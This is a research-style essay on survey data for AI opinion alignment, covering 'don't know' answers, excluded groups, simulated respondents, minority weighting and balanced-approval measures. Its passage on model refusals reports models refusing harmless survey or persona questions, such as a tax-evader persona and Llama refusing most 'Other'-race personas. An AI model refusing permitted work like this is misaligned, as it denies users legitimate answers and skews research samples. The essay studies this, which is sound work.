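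Newer data exist, but they arrive with a delay. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset about six and a half times the size of OpinionQA that draws on 53 later Pew waves. By January 2025, Pew had released individual answers only up to wave 132, which probably dates from 2023. Pew's 2026 study of political values used a November 2025 survey of 10,357 people, which could eventually replace the July 2021 wave. Until then, a developer could check which of OpinionQA's questions Pew or Gallup has asked again since 2021, and stop using the old answers where opinion has clearly changed.

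## "Don't know" answers and refusals

People who stay in a survey panel can still skip a question, refuse to answer it or say "don't know". Survey researchers call this item non-response, to distinguish it from not taking the survey at all. Pollsters and AI researchers often delete these answers before estimating public opinion. On some subjects, this makes an undecided public appear to have a clear majority view.

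### How 30% becomes 60%

Suppose a survey asks whether a death sentence should require a unanimous jury, and finds 30% for, 20% against and 50% "don't know". OpinionQA's alignment score leaves out refusals and rescales the rest, because, as Santurkar and colleagues explain, "refused" has no natural place on a scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Doing the same to the "don't know" answers here gives

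0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

so the public now seems to favor unanimous juries by 60 to 40. That is correct only if the undecided half would also split 60 to 40. Depending on what they think, true support could be anything from 30% to 80%. Rescaling also inflates small minorities. A view with 6% support rises to 12%, enough to pass a 10% threshold for including it in an answer.

The alignment score also leaves out models' refusals. A model that refused 99 times out of 100 and split its remaining answers 60 to 40 would perfectly match a public whose remaining answers split the same way, so Santurkar and colleagues reported refusal rates separately. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which compares simulated survey-takers with real ones, still drops "don't know" and "refused" from each question and rescales the rest. It leaves adding an option to abstain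 to future work.

People refused to answer OpinionQA's questions only 1.5% of the time, so there was little to delete. But most of its questions don't seem to have offered "don't know" or "not sure", so people without an opinion had to pick a side or skip the question.

### What happens when surveys offer the option

Many pollsters deliberately leave out a "don't know" option. An influential 2002 study by Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that offering one encourages people to avoid the effort of forming an opinion, without improving the remaining answers. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this practice online with 4,810 Americans. For each of eight policies, everyone could say whether they supported or opposed it, or skip the question, but only a randomly chosen half saw a "don't know" option.

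People who saw a "don't know" option gave no opinion 15% of the time. Those who didn't see it could skip questions but skipped only 10 out of 19,240, so the right to skip is no substitute for the option. One participant answered "don't know" about the estate tax, later got the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

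People were most uncertain about the estate tax, with 38.5% choosing "don't know". A majority wanted to abolish the tax when that option wasn't offered, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was. Across the eight policies, average support fell from 67.3% to 58.8% when people could say they didn't know.

The balance between supporters and opponents barely changed, though. Among people who took a side, the option changed support by an average of one percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant, and by three points at most. Deleting "don't know" answers will therefore seldom change which side is ahead, but it hides whether that side has a majority of the whole public.

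A "don't know" option can change how groups compare. People who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly split almost evenly on the estate tax when they had to choose. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. On abortion and infrastructure, the option changed whether the best-informed or the worst-informed people seemed more supportive. Researchers who compare a model with people of different education levels could mistake some of this guessing for a difference in values.

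### Opinions formed on the spot

The suspicion that many survey answers are guesses goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. His 1964 study used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin flips would have produced 10. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, one would expect the answers four years apart to match less well.

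Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. If a share s has fixed opinions and the rest flip a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to equal 0.65, s must be 0.30, so only 30% would have a real opinion. The model fit the answers to one question almost perfectly. That question was about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and Converse estimated that under 20% of voters had real opinions on it.

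Other researchers reanalyzed the interviews and argued that people had stable attitudes, but vague wording in the questions made their answers inconsistent. Smith (1981) reviews this dispute in *Nonattitudes* and finds substantial evidence that people do invent opinions, but doubts that the public divides neatly into those with firm views and those with none.

Some people give opinions on things that don't exist. In a 1980 study by George Bishop and colleagues, 33% of respondents in the Cincinnati area took sides on an invented law, the Public Affairs Act. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate invented policies. They report that in the American studies, the share giving an opinion fell from about a third to around one in ten when interviewers first asked whether people had one. Bishop, Tuchfarber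 and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran experiments with three invented issues and attributed these opinions largely to pressure to answer, which comes from the question wording and from how interviewers handle "don't know".

Opinions from people who know nothing about an issue aren't always random. Smith describes an experiment with a real but obscure bill, the Monetary Control Act, in which many people inferred that the bill was meant to control inflation and supported it for that reason. It was actually about bank regulation, so their answers reflected their views on inflation rather than on the bill.

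The polling company YouGov later repeated the question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act in Britain. *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* (Jones) reports that 9% wanted to repeal the Act and 9% wanted to keep it. Deleting the other 82% and rescaling would make the public appear evenly split.

### Whose views disappear

Deleting "don't know" answers skews the balance of opinion if the people who give them would have split differently from everyone else. In *Silent Voices* (2005), the political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that they often would have, and calls the resulting error "exclusion bias". On welfare, people with little money or education find it harder to turn their needs into a policy opinion, so polls that drop these answers understate support for government help and make the public look too conservative. On race, some people say "don't know" to hide a view that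 others might condemn, so dropping their answers makes the public look too liberal. No single correction for political lean would fix both errors.

*The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) examines survey answers on school integration. In 1992 the American National Election Studies asked whether the federal government should see to it that black and white children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked whether people were concerned enough to favor a side, and 35.3% gave no opinion. Of those who gave one, 49.4% supported federal action.

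To estimate the views of the third who didn't answer, Berinsky fitted two equations together. One predicted who would answer, using traits such as education, political knowledge and how often people discussed politics. The other predicted which side they would take. Berinsky estimated ρ, the correlation between the unmeasured influences on answering and on supporting integration, at 0.75. A ρ of zero would mean that people who didn't answer had the same views as similar people who did. The positive estimate means that the unmeasured influences that made people more willing to answer also tended to make them support integration. Correcting for this lowered estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%.

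That is a very large correction. Even if every silent person had opposed federal action, support would have been

0.647 × 49.4% = 32.0%

and if all of them had supported it, 67.3%. An estimate of 35.9% is close to the bottom of this range, and it implies that only about 11% of the silent people were in favor.

The main objection is that the method fills in answers nobody gave. It assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and that some traits, such as political knowledge, affect whether people answer but have no direct effect on which side they take. If either assumption is wrong, the correction can be wrong too, and the mistake won't show up in the survey data. A positive ρ also doesn't show whether someone is hiding their opposition or has never thought about the issue. Elkjær and Wlezien cite several later studies, some of them on factual questions,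 which found that "don't know" answers are mostly sincere.

Berinsky concedes that nothing observable can confirm the integration estimate, so he tests the method on an election. In the 1989 race for mayor of New York, a poll that ended the day before the vote gave David Dinkins, who was black, 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates. He won with 51.2%. Berinsky's correction lowered Dinkins's predicted share from 55.3% to 51.8%.

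This is decent evidence that undecided voters leaned toward Dinkins's white opponent, Rudolph Giuliani. If nobody else changed their mind and all the undecided voted for one of the two, about four in five of them must have chosen Giuliani. But this is only one election, and some of Dinkins's professed supporters may have misled the pollsters or stayed at home. The result also can't show that the method is accurate on school integration, where people had no vote to cast and may not have had a settled view to hide.

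### What a large share should mean for an assistant

A large "don't know" share is arguably a good reason for an assistant to explain an issue without taking a side. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in the other respondents' average confidence. If half the public has no opinion on unanimous juries, many of the 30% in favor are probably unsure as well, which makes them a poor basis for a recommendation. An assistant's recommendation may also have more influence on people who have no view yet. In the 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, neutral voters moved further toward Biden than committed voters did.

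The share of people who answer "don't know" is an unreliable measure of what people need from an assistant, because it depends on whether the pollster offered that option and people choose it for different reasons. Smith found that perhaps a third to a half of those who give no opinion are torn between the two sides. An assistant could help them by setting out the strongest arguments, while someone who has never heard of the issue needs to know what the policy does. Someone who asks an assistant about an issue also may not resemble the public, since they cared enough to ask.

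A small share of "don't know" answers doesn't justify taking a side either. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, no more than about 13% said "don't know" about abortion, yet few questions are more contested. And a question that evidence can settle isn't open just because the public doesn't know the answer.

The "don't know" share can help an assistant decide how much to explain, but it shouldn't determine whether the assistant takes a side. On the estate tax, a good default would be to explain who pays it and what abolishing it would change, then give the arguments. An assistant that cites a poll should also give all three figures, 30% for, 20% against and 50% "don't know", because people who read only "60% of those with an opinion" may remember it as 60% of everyone.

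### How often models refuse

In the 2023 tests, OpenAI's three text-davinci models chose "refused" 1.8–3.8% of the time, close to the human rate of 1.5%. The other six models chose it 13–21% of the time, probably because they were answering almost at random rather than because they were reluctant to answer. Random choice among five options would produce a 20% refusal rate. The text-davinci models nearly always took a stance in the multiple-choice test, even though developers had encouraged models trained on human feedback not to take one on contentious issues.

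A newer comparison suggests that people and models can avoid the same questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 questions about values from the European Social Survey. People answered 45.4 of them on average, leaving about 3% blank. The two they skipped most often asked where they stood on the left–right scale (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). For each of these two questions, at least one model completely refused to answer, and the researchers left both out of their main analysis. A model's alignment score in such a study therefore reflects its answers to the less sensitive questions.

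How often current models refuse depends heavily on the form of the request. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) put several kinds of question to eight models, and five of them gave usable answers more than 97% of the time. Refusals reached 8.6% when the researchers asked the models directly how much of one outcome they would trade for another. The study treats a refusal as evidence about the question rather than as missing data.

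What comes before a question can also affect whether a model answers it. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined a survey about its worldview in all 173 recorded runs where the survey followed a conversation that touched on the model's own nature. It objected that it would have to defend positions on "deeply contested questions". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused when it was asked to answer as a tax evader whether the world seems "pretty safe", replying that tax evasion is illegal. It answered all 18 questions when it played the three other characters.

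Refusals like that one can distort a simulated survey much as Berinsky says "don't know" answers distort a real one. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer a survey about abortion as 627 imaginary people. The model refused to answer as 8–10% of them in each of three runs, but it refused at least once for 75% of those whose race was listed as "Other", compared with 8.1% of white ones. Some refusals cited the persona's age, and others said that the model couldn't condone abortion. A researcher who deleted all the refusals and rescaled the rest would have a sample missing most of one racial group, for reasons unrelated to its members' views on abortion.

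## Groups missing from the surveys

Pollsters choose people from a list called a sampling frame, so a survey misses anyone who isn't on the list, even if they would gladly answer. Pew Research Center uses the US Postal Service's list of home addresses, which Pew says covers between 90% and 98% of the population. Pew also limits its panel surveys to adults living outside institutions such as prisons, and interviews them only in English and Spanish.

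### People the pollster cannot choose

Figures exist for several of the groups these limits exclude. *Correctional Populations in the United States, 2023* (Gann and Kaeble, 2025) counts people in prisons and jails. KFF's *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* gives the number living in certified nursing facilities, and USAFacts' *How many homeless people are in the US?* (2026) reports the government's one-night count of homeless people. According to Pew Research Center's *Polling methods are changing*, 99% of US adults speak English or Spanish well enough to take a survey, which leaves out 1%.

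| Group | Size | Why Pew misses them |
|---|---|---|
| People under 18 | About 70 million | It surveys adults |
| Adults who speak too little English or Spanish | About 2.6 million | It offers no other language |
| People in prisons and jails | 1,852,900 (end of 2023) | It leaves out institutions |
| Residents of certified nursing facilities | About 1.24 million (July 2025) | It leaves out institutions |
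| Homeless people | 745,652 (January 2025) | Most have no home address |

The number of children is inferred from the incarceration rates that Gann and Kaeble report. The same prisoners amount to 700 per 100,000 adults and 550 per 100,000 residents of all ages, so adults make up 550/700, or 79%, of residents, and children the other 21%.

Weighting can't bring back prisoners or nursing-home residents, because the census benchmarks Pew uses leave them out too. For national results this hardly matters. Together, prisoners, nursing-home residents and homeless people number about 3.8 million, or roughly 1.5% of adults. Suppose 60% of everyone else would keep the death penalty but only 20% of these people would. Including them would change the national figure by

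0.015 × (20 − 60) = −0.6 points

The unlisted addresses could matter more, since the 2–10% of people they represent may well outnumber those three groups combined.

The absence of prisoners is more serious when a developer uses a survey to decide which views an answer should include. Some prisoners know from experience what a life sentence is like, and some are awaiting execution. Pew can reach some people with related experience, because most of the 3.8 million adults on probation or parole live in ordinary homes, but its mailed invitations don't reach anyone on death row.

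Pollsters deliberately leave out children. Few people would object to excluding a seven-year-old, but it is harder to justify excluding a 17-year-old who asks an assistant whether to lower the voting age. There are also enough children to change a national result. If their views differed from adults' by 20 points, including them would move the result by about four points.

Interviewing only in English can badly distort a survey's result for a group while barely changing the national result. In a 2012 survey of 3,511 Asian Americans that Pew Research Center commissioned, support for keeping abortion mostly or always legal was 60% among people interviewed in English and 35% among those interviewed in an Asian language. If a third of Asian Americans could answer only in an Asian language, true support would be about 52%, but an English-only survey would report 60%. Asian Americans were 5.9%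 of adults when Pew published these figures, so that eight-point error would shift the national result by only half a point.

### What 40 answers can tell

A pollster can reach members of a group and still learn very little about it. Suppose 40 members of a small church answer a question about the death penalty, and half would keep it. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.155

or about 15 points either way, so support in the church could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Unequal weights make this worse. In its August 2026 wave, Pew had 252 respondents born in 2001 or later and gave them a margin of 7.5 points, while the simple formula gives 6.2. Statisticians call the increase in variance behind such a gap the design effect. If it were as large for the church, the margin would be about 19 points.

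The surveys behind OpinionQA had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, so a group that makes up 1% of the public would account for about 25 to 102 of them. Combining traits leaves even fewer people. If a quarter of that group lives in the West and a quarter of those Westerners are 65 or over, the largest survey would include about six people with all three traits.

Small samples can also make a model look worse than it is, so part of a low score for a group with few respondents may be noise. Suppose a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a model matches that split perfectly. With 40 respondents, the survey result will differ from the group's true split by about six percentage points on average, so the model's alignment score will average 0.94 instead of 1.

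### Countries without data, and people in other countries

The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, leaving out most of the world's countries. Liu and colleagues explain that its questionnaire is available in every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. In a country of 100 million, 14 million people could share a first language and still have to answer in another one.

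A survey can include a country and still lack usable answers to sensitive questions. The government may forbid pollsters to ask about the ruling party, or people may give whatever answer seems safe. A bigger sample wouldn't fix either problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that models matched Myanmar and Egypt poorly because the training data contain too little from such countries. If people there also answered cautiously, some of the mismatch comes from the survey, and a developer who trained a model to match the survey answers more closely could teach it the official line.

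The surveys also leave out people who are affected by a policy but live outside the country surveyed. One OpinionQA question asks whether the United States should limit the number of Chinese students, and another asks how much priority it should give to limiting North Korea's power. Santurkar and colleagues took the answers from surveys of US residents, which could include a Chinese student already in Ohio but not one in Chengdu who hoped to apply.

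Americans have a good claim to decide their own government's policy, so a poll of Americans is the right source for what the American public wants, though a poor one for how the policy affects everyone else. An assistant can describe what a limit would mean for applicants in China without claiming to know what percentage of them oppose it.

### The groups that models match worst

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine of their models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The match was even worse for Orthodox Christians than for Mormons.

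The researchers suspected that the people who rated replies during training were partly responsible. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for its InstructGPT models were 65 or over, and crowdsourcing companies may also struggle to recruit widowed people and frequent worshippers. The researchers' scores only partly support this explanation. The table shows how much better two OpenAI models, davinci and the newer text-davinci-003, matched one group than another. Only text-davinci-003 had human-feedback training.

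| Better-matched group, compared with worse-matched group | Gap for davinci | Gap for text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29, compared with 65 or over | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Never married, compared with widowed | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Roman Catholic, compared with Mormon | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Roman Catholic, compared with Orthodox | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| Attends services a few times a year, compared with more than once a week | 0.010 | 0.016 |

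Raters can't have caused the age gap in davinci, because it wasn't trained on human ratings. The gap almost vanished in the later model. It may have arisen because davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, which favors groups with divided opinions. Sampling noise may also have lowered the scores of the smallest religions.

The raters are a better explanation for religious attendance, where the gap grew, and for education. The older model matched people who hadn't finished high school better than people with postgraduate degrees, by 0.801 to 0.775. The later model reversed this, scoring 0.684 for the first group and 0.716 for the second. Many of OpenAI's reported raters had degrees, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI hasn't published who rated replies for its commercial models.

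Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) scored five models out of 100. On average, they scored 85.1 for people aged 18–29, 82.7 for those 65 or over and 81.6 for widowed people. Most of the age gap came from one small model, OLMo-2-7B, which scored 68.9 for the youngest group and 62.1 for the oldest. Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 and 92.1 for the same groups. It did worse for people without a high school diploma, at 88.8, than for people with some college education, at 93.7. All five models are now old, but their scores suggest that age is not a fixed weakness of language models and that education deserves at least as much attention.

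A model can also fail religious people by leaving religion out of its answers, which a multiple-choice score won't detect. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested for this by putting 150 questions about everyday ethical decisions to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and recording whether each answer mentioned religion. It then compared the results with people's expectations of when religion should come up. The comparison matters because a devout person asking how to forgive a brother may want a religious perspective, while someone asking about a parking dispute probably doesn't.

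### Finding more people, or borrowing from similar ones

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means surveying more members of a small group than its share of the population would produce. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes larger recruitment drives for Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023. Weighting then keeps the extra respondents from skewing the national result.

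Before its 2023 drive, Pew had a panel of about 15,000 people, of whom only about 400 (2.7%) were Asian American, less than half their share of adults. Four hundred answers give a margin of error of about five points before any design effect, which is good enough for many purposes. But getting 400 answers from a group that makes up 1% of the public is expensive if the pollster has no list of its members. At Pew's cumulative response rate of about 3%, the pollster would have to send around 1.2 million letters.

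A larger sample also doesn't help people who can't read the questionnaire. Courthouse News reports that Pew addressed this in a separate study of Asian Americans by holding 66 focus groups in 18 languages, then surveying 7,006 people in six languages. Pacific Islanders, whose history is quite different, would still need their own survey.

When a pollster can't find more people, partial pooling makes better use of the few who answered. It combines a group's own result with a prediction based on similar groups:

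estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × prediction

w = τ² / (τ² + 0.25/n)

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, 0.25/n is roughly the variance due to chance, and τ is how far groups typically differ from their predictions. Suppose 70% of a group's respondents would keep the death penalty, the prediction from similar groups is 55%, and τ is ten points.

| Respondents | Weight on own result (w) | Estimate |
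|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 40 | 0.62 | 64% |
| 400 | 0.94 | 69% |

The usual version for opinion surveys is multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. The regression estimates opinion in every combination of traits, such as Catholics over 65 in the South, by pooling information across age groups, religions and regions. Poststratification then multiplies each estimate by the number of such people in the population and adds up the results.

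MRP works well when groups resemble their neighbors, but it makes unusual groups look ordinary, especially when few of their members answered. If 80% of a small church would keep the death penalty but data from its neighbors suggest 55%, the estimate with four typical respondents from the church would be about 58%. A developer looking for views that an assistant neglects could miss the church's view. MRP also requires the number of people with each combination of traits. The US census doesn't ask about religion, so counts that include it have to come from another survey.

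Researchers should publish the number of respondents in each group. Santurkar and colleagues list group scores to three decimal places with no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether Orthodox Christians really differ from Mormons. Researchers shouldn't drop every group with fewer than, say, 100 respondents, because developers can at least see from a wide margin of error that someone should survey more people.

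### Simulated respondents

A cheaper idea is to have a model answer as the missing people would, but there is strong evidence against relying on this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a study from September 2026, six models answered policy questions as imaginary Koreans. Each model's answers differed from the real population's by an average of between 23 and 31 percentage points.

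GPT-6-sol's answers were off by an average of at least 21 points for every demographic group, and sometimes reversed the differences between groups. One question was whether to tackle environmental problems mainly through tougher penalties or voluntary effort. Only 32% of the personas aged 60 or over chose penalties, the lowest share of any age group. Among real people aged 60 or over, 53% chose penalties, a higher share than among those aged 19–29.

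The personas were also far too alike. When GPT-6-sol chose each persona's top two answers to a question, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people matched in the same way. Longer biographies didn't help. The average error was 30 points with basic demographic details and 31 with a full life story. This is a bad sign for small groups, because such a model would probably make all the elderly Mormon widows it played sound alike.

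Other models have failed in a similar way. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that when two fairly large models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, answered as members of demographic groups, they matched OpinionQA's human answers less closely than random guessing did. In 88% of cases, Llama put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option. It was still good at identifying the majority's opinion.

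The Korean researchers built 498 personas from real people's survey records about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Support among the personas ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% among the real participants. The models usually identified which of two groups was more supportive when the real gap exceeded five points, but their figures for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

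Asking a model to estimate a group's answers works better than asking it to play the group's members, as the study of European populations found with Claude. But a developer can check these estimates only for groups that somebody has already surveyed. Nobody would notice errors in the estimates for unsurveyed groups, which are the ones that most need simulating.

Regions with little data raise the same difficulty. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used nine models from eight laboratories to place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales such as economic policy and attitudes to Iran. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But Gara warns that models trained on overlapping text may make the same mistakes, and nobody has yet checked the ratings against human experts. In an early trial, giving one model documents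 to work from changed its ratings more than switching to a different model did. The ratings also cover only parties, whose positions are a poor guide to public opinion where elections aren't free.

Gara's rule is to leave a blank where a scale doesn't apply to a party, since entering a zero would invent a centrist position for it. Developers should likewise record that they have no estimate for unsurveyed groups, instead of filling the gap with the national average or a model's guess.

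Simulated people may still be useful for suggesting arguments. The Korean researchers found that their personas gave varied reasons on both sides, but couldn't test whether real people would give the same ones. A developer could have a model list what an elderly prisoner might say about early release, then show the list to prisoners and ask what is missing.

### How much a group of 1% should count

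Even a perfect count of a small group's opinions wouldn't settle how much of an answer should be given to those opinions. Suppose a user asks whether the government should ban slaughtering animals without stunning them first. Some Jews and Muslims believe their religion requires this kind of slaughter. Imagine they make up 1% of the public and nearly all oppose a ban, while most other people support one.

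An assistant could give these believers 1% of its answers. This would count everyone equally and spare AI companies from deciding which groups deserve special attention. But if the assistant samples its answers from public opinion, about 99 users in 100 will never hear these believers' view. If it divides each answer in proportion, they get three words of a 300-word reply. Equal counting also ignores how much is at stake for each person. A ban would barely affect most of its supporters, while some of its opponents would have to give up meat or break a religious rule.

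Another possibility is to give the group a veto over the assistant's default answers on the subject. The best argument for this is that a small group can otherwise lose every vote on every issue. A majority can also misdescribe a minority's beliefs without noticing, because few of its members know those beliefs well. Stray's rule of equal approval also protects a small side from being outvoted, but under that rule both sides judge an answer and neither has the power to block it.

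The trouble with a veto is what happens after a group uses it. If the assistant falls silent, the group has stopped everyone else from hearing the case for a ban. Vetoes also add up. If 100 groups each had one and each rejected 5% of answers independently, only 0.6% of answers would survive:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006

Someone would also have to decide who speaks for the group. Its most active organizations might reject an answer that most of its members would accept, and a survey with 40 respondents couldn't show whether this had happened.

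The third possibility, including the group's view in every answer on matters that affect the group, seems the best of the three. The assistant would explain why some Jews and Muslims oppose the ban, and would also give the argument that stunning reduces suffering. It could add that most people support the ban, so that the objection doesn't look more popular than it is. Supporters of the ban would lose very little, since the answer would still give their argument in full.

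The weak point is deciding who is affected, because almost everyone can claim to be. Farmers, butchers and taxpayers all have some stake in slaughter rules, and an answer that included every group with a stake would be too long to be useful. A workable test is whether the policy would change what members of a group can do, or what happens to them, much more than it would for other people. Observant Jews and Muslims pass this test on slaughter, prisoners on executions, and Chinese applicants on student visas. These groups qualify even if they fall below 10% in a survey or don't appear in one.

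Developers would have to check that assistants follow such a rule, because models tend to underrepresent minority views even when those views are in the text they are given. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two subjects, one of them tariffs, and had models summarize them. Every model's summaries were less representative of people who thought they held a minority view than of everyone else. The researchers think the models overlooked these views on tariffs because so few people expressed them.

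An assistant should also avoid presenting a group as unanimous. Some observant Muslims accept stunning animals before slaughter, and with only 40 respondents, an assistant usually can't be more precise than "many." People who demand a veto fear that an assistant will repeat falsehoods about a minority or treat its members as less than human. A rule against doing that to anyone addresses this fear better than a veto would.

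## Answers that opposing sides rate as fair

A developer can survey people about whether an assistant's answer is fair instead of asking where they stand on the issue. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty might both say that the same answer treated their view fairly. If they do, the developer doesn't have to decide which of them is right or find out how many people agree with each.

### From Wikipedia to maximum equal approval

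Wikipedia's volunteer editors faced this problem early, because people with opposing views were writing the same articles. Under an early version of the site's neutral point of view policy, they were to avoid endless edit wars by presenting competing views "in a way that is more or less acceptable to their adherents", without asserting that any of them was correct. The people who hold a view judge whether the description of it is acceptable, but they don't have to accept the other side's view or like the article.

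In 2025, Stray proposed scoring answers on this test by asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that it may represent others too. Among the answers that every side approves of at the same rate, the assistant should give the one with the highest rate. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. The argument for equal rates is that the people on each side deserve equal respect, and it doesn't assume that their views are equally good. Stray expected low rates on the most bitter questions, perhaps 20% on each side for whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, because partisans tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them.

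Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval scores, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The best answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

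y* = the y on the frontier that minimizes |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose researchers test four answers to a question about the death penalty:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gives both cases at equal length | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Gives both cases but leans toward abolition | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Declines to answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

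Declining to answer has the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings, but both sides prefer the answer that gives both cases at equal length, so declining isn't on the frontier. The other three answers are on it, and the equal-length answer has the smallest gap among them. If answers off the frontier were allowed, the rule would favor any answer that both sides disliked equally.

Instead of minimizing the gap between the two sides' scores, researchers could minimize the ratio between them or choose the answer whose lower score is highest. If they could test every possible answer, all three methods should pick the same one, where the frontier crosses the line of equal approval. With only a few answers, the methods can disagree. For example, if the two sides give one answer 0.70 and 0.60 and another 0.59 and 0.66, minimizing the gap selects the second answer, while maximizing the lower score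 selects the first.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues then tested the definition on 7,434 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, and released the results as the PARETO dataset. They chose 20 issues that are mainly about values, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral ("Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?") to charged ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?").

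Each of the 200 questions got eight answers, making 1,600 in all. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short opening, one paragraph per side and a closing on the trade-offs. The researchers limited answers to about 150 words, turned off the models' extended reasoning and varied which side came first in the balanced answers.

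Participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was best |
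|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

The balanced answer did best on 60% of the issues. Compared with GPT's default, it raised conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lowered liberals' by 0.03. Grok's default was almost as even, but both sides usually preferred other answers.

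Four of the five defaults leaned liberal on average, and GPT's leaned the most, but the lean varied by issue. Most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on constitutional protection for hate speech. Grok did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation.

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is less impressive than it may sound, because 0.50 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". A group in which 40% agreed and 60% had no opinion either way would score 0.60. The results for single issues are also less certain than the averages. Each kind of answer got about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 per side if the sides were equal. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is

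1.96 × 0.3 / √93 = 0.06

which is as large as many of the differences between answers. Luck may therefore have decided the winner on some issues.

People approved of a balanced answer almost as much as one that argued their own side. The one-sided answer scored about 0.75, and the balanced answer scored 0.06 less, a drop of about 8%. The drop was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

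When an answer argued only for people's own side instead of covering both, their average agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2%. Ratings from one side therefore can't show that an answer favors that side, so the rule needs ratings from both.

Answers to charged questions got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones. This may be partly because models adapt to the asker. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that once a user reveals a belief, models' answers cover fewer of the views people hold.

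### Counting the viewpoints an answer covers

Two paragraphs can satisfy both sides of a debate and still leave out many of the views within them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this with a test called OvertonBench. Its score is the share of viewpoints that an answer covers:

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

The study recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific and used 60 questions, 15 political and 45 about matters such as family, work and religion. Each participant answered three of the questions in their own words, then voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their own view. A model covered a viewpoint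 if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

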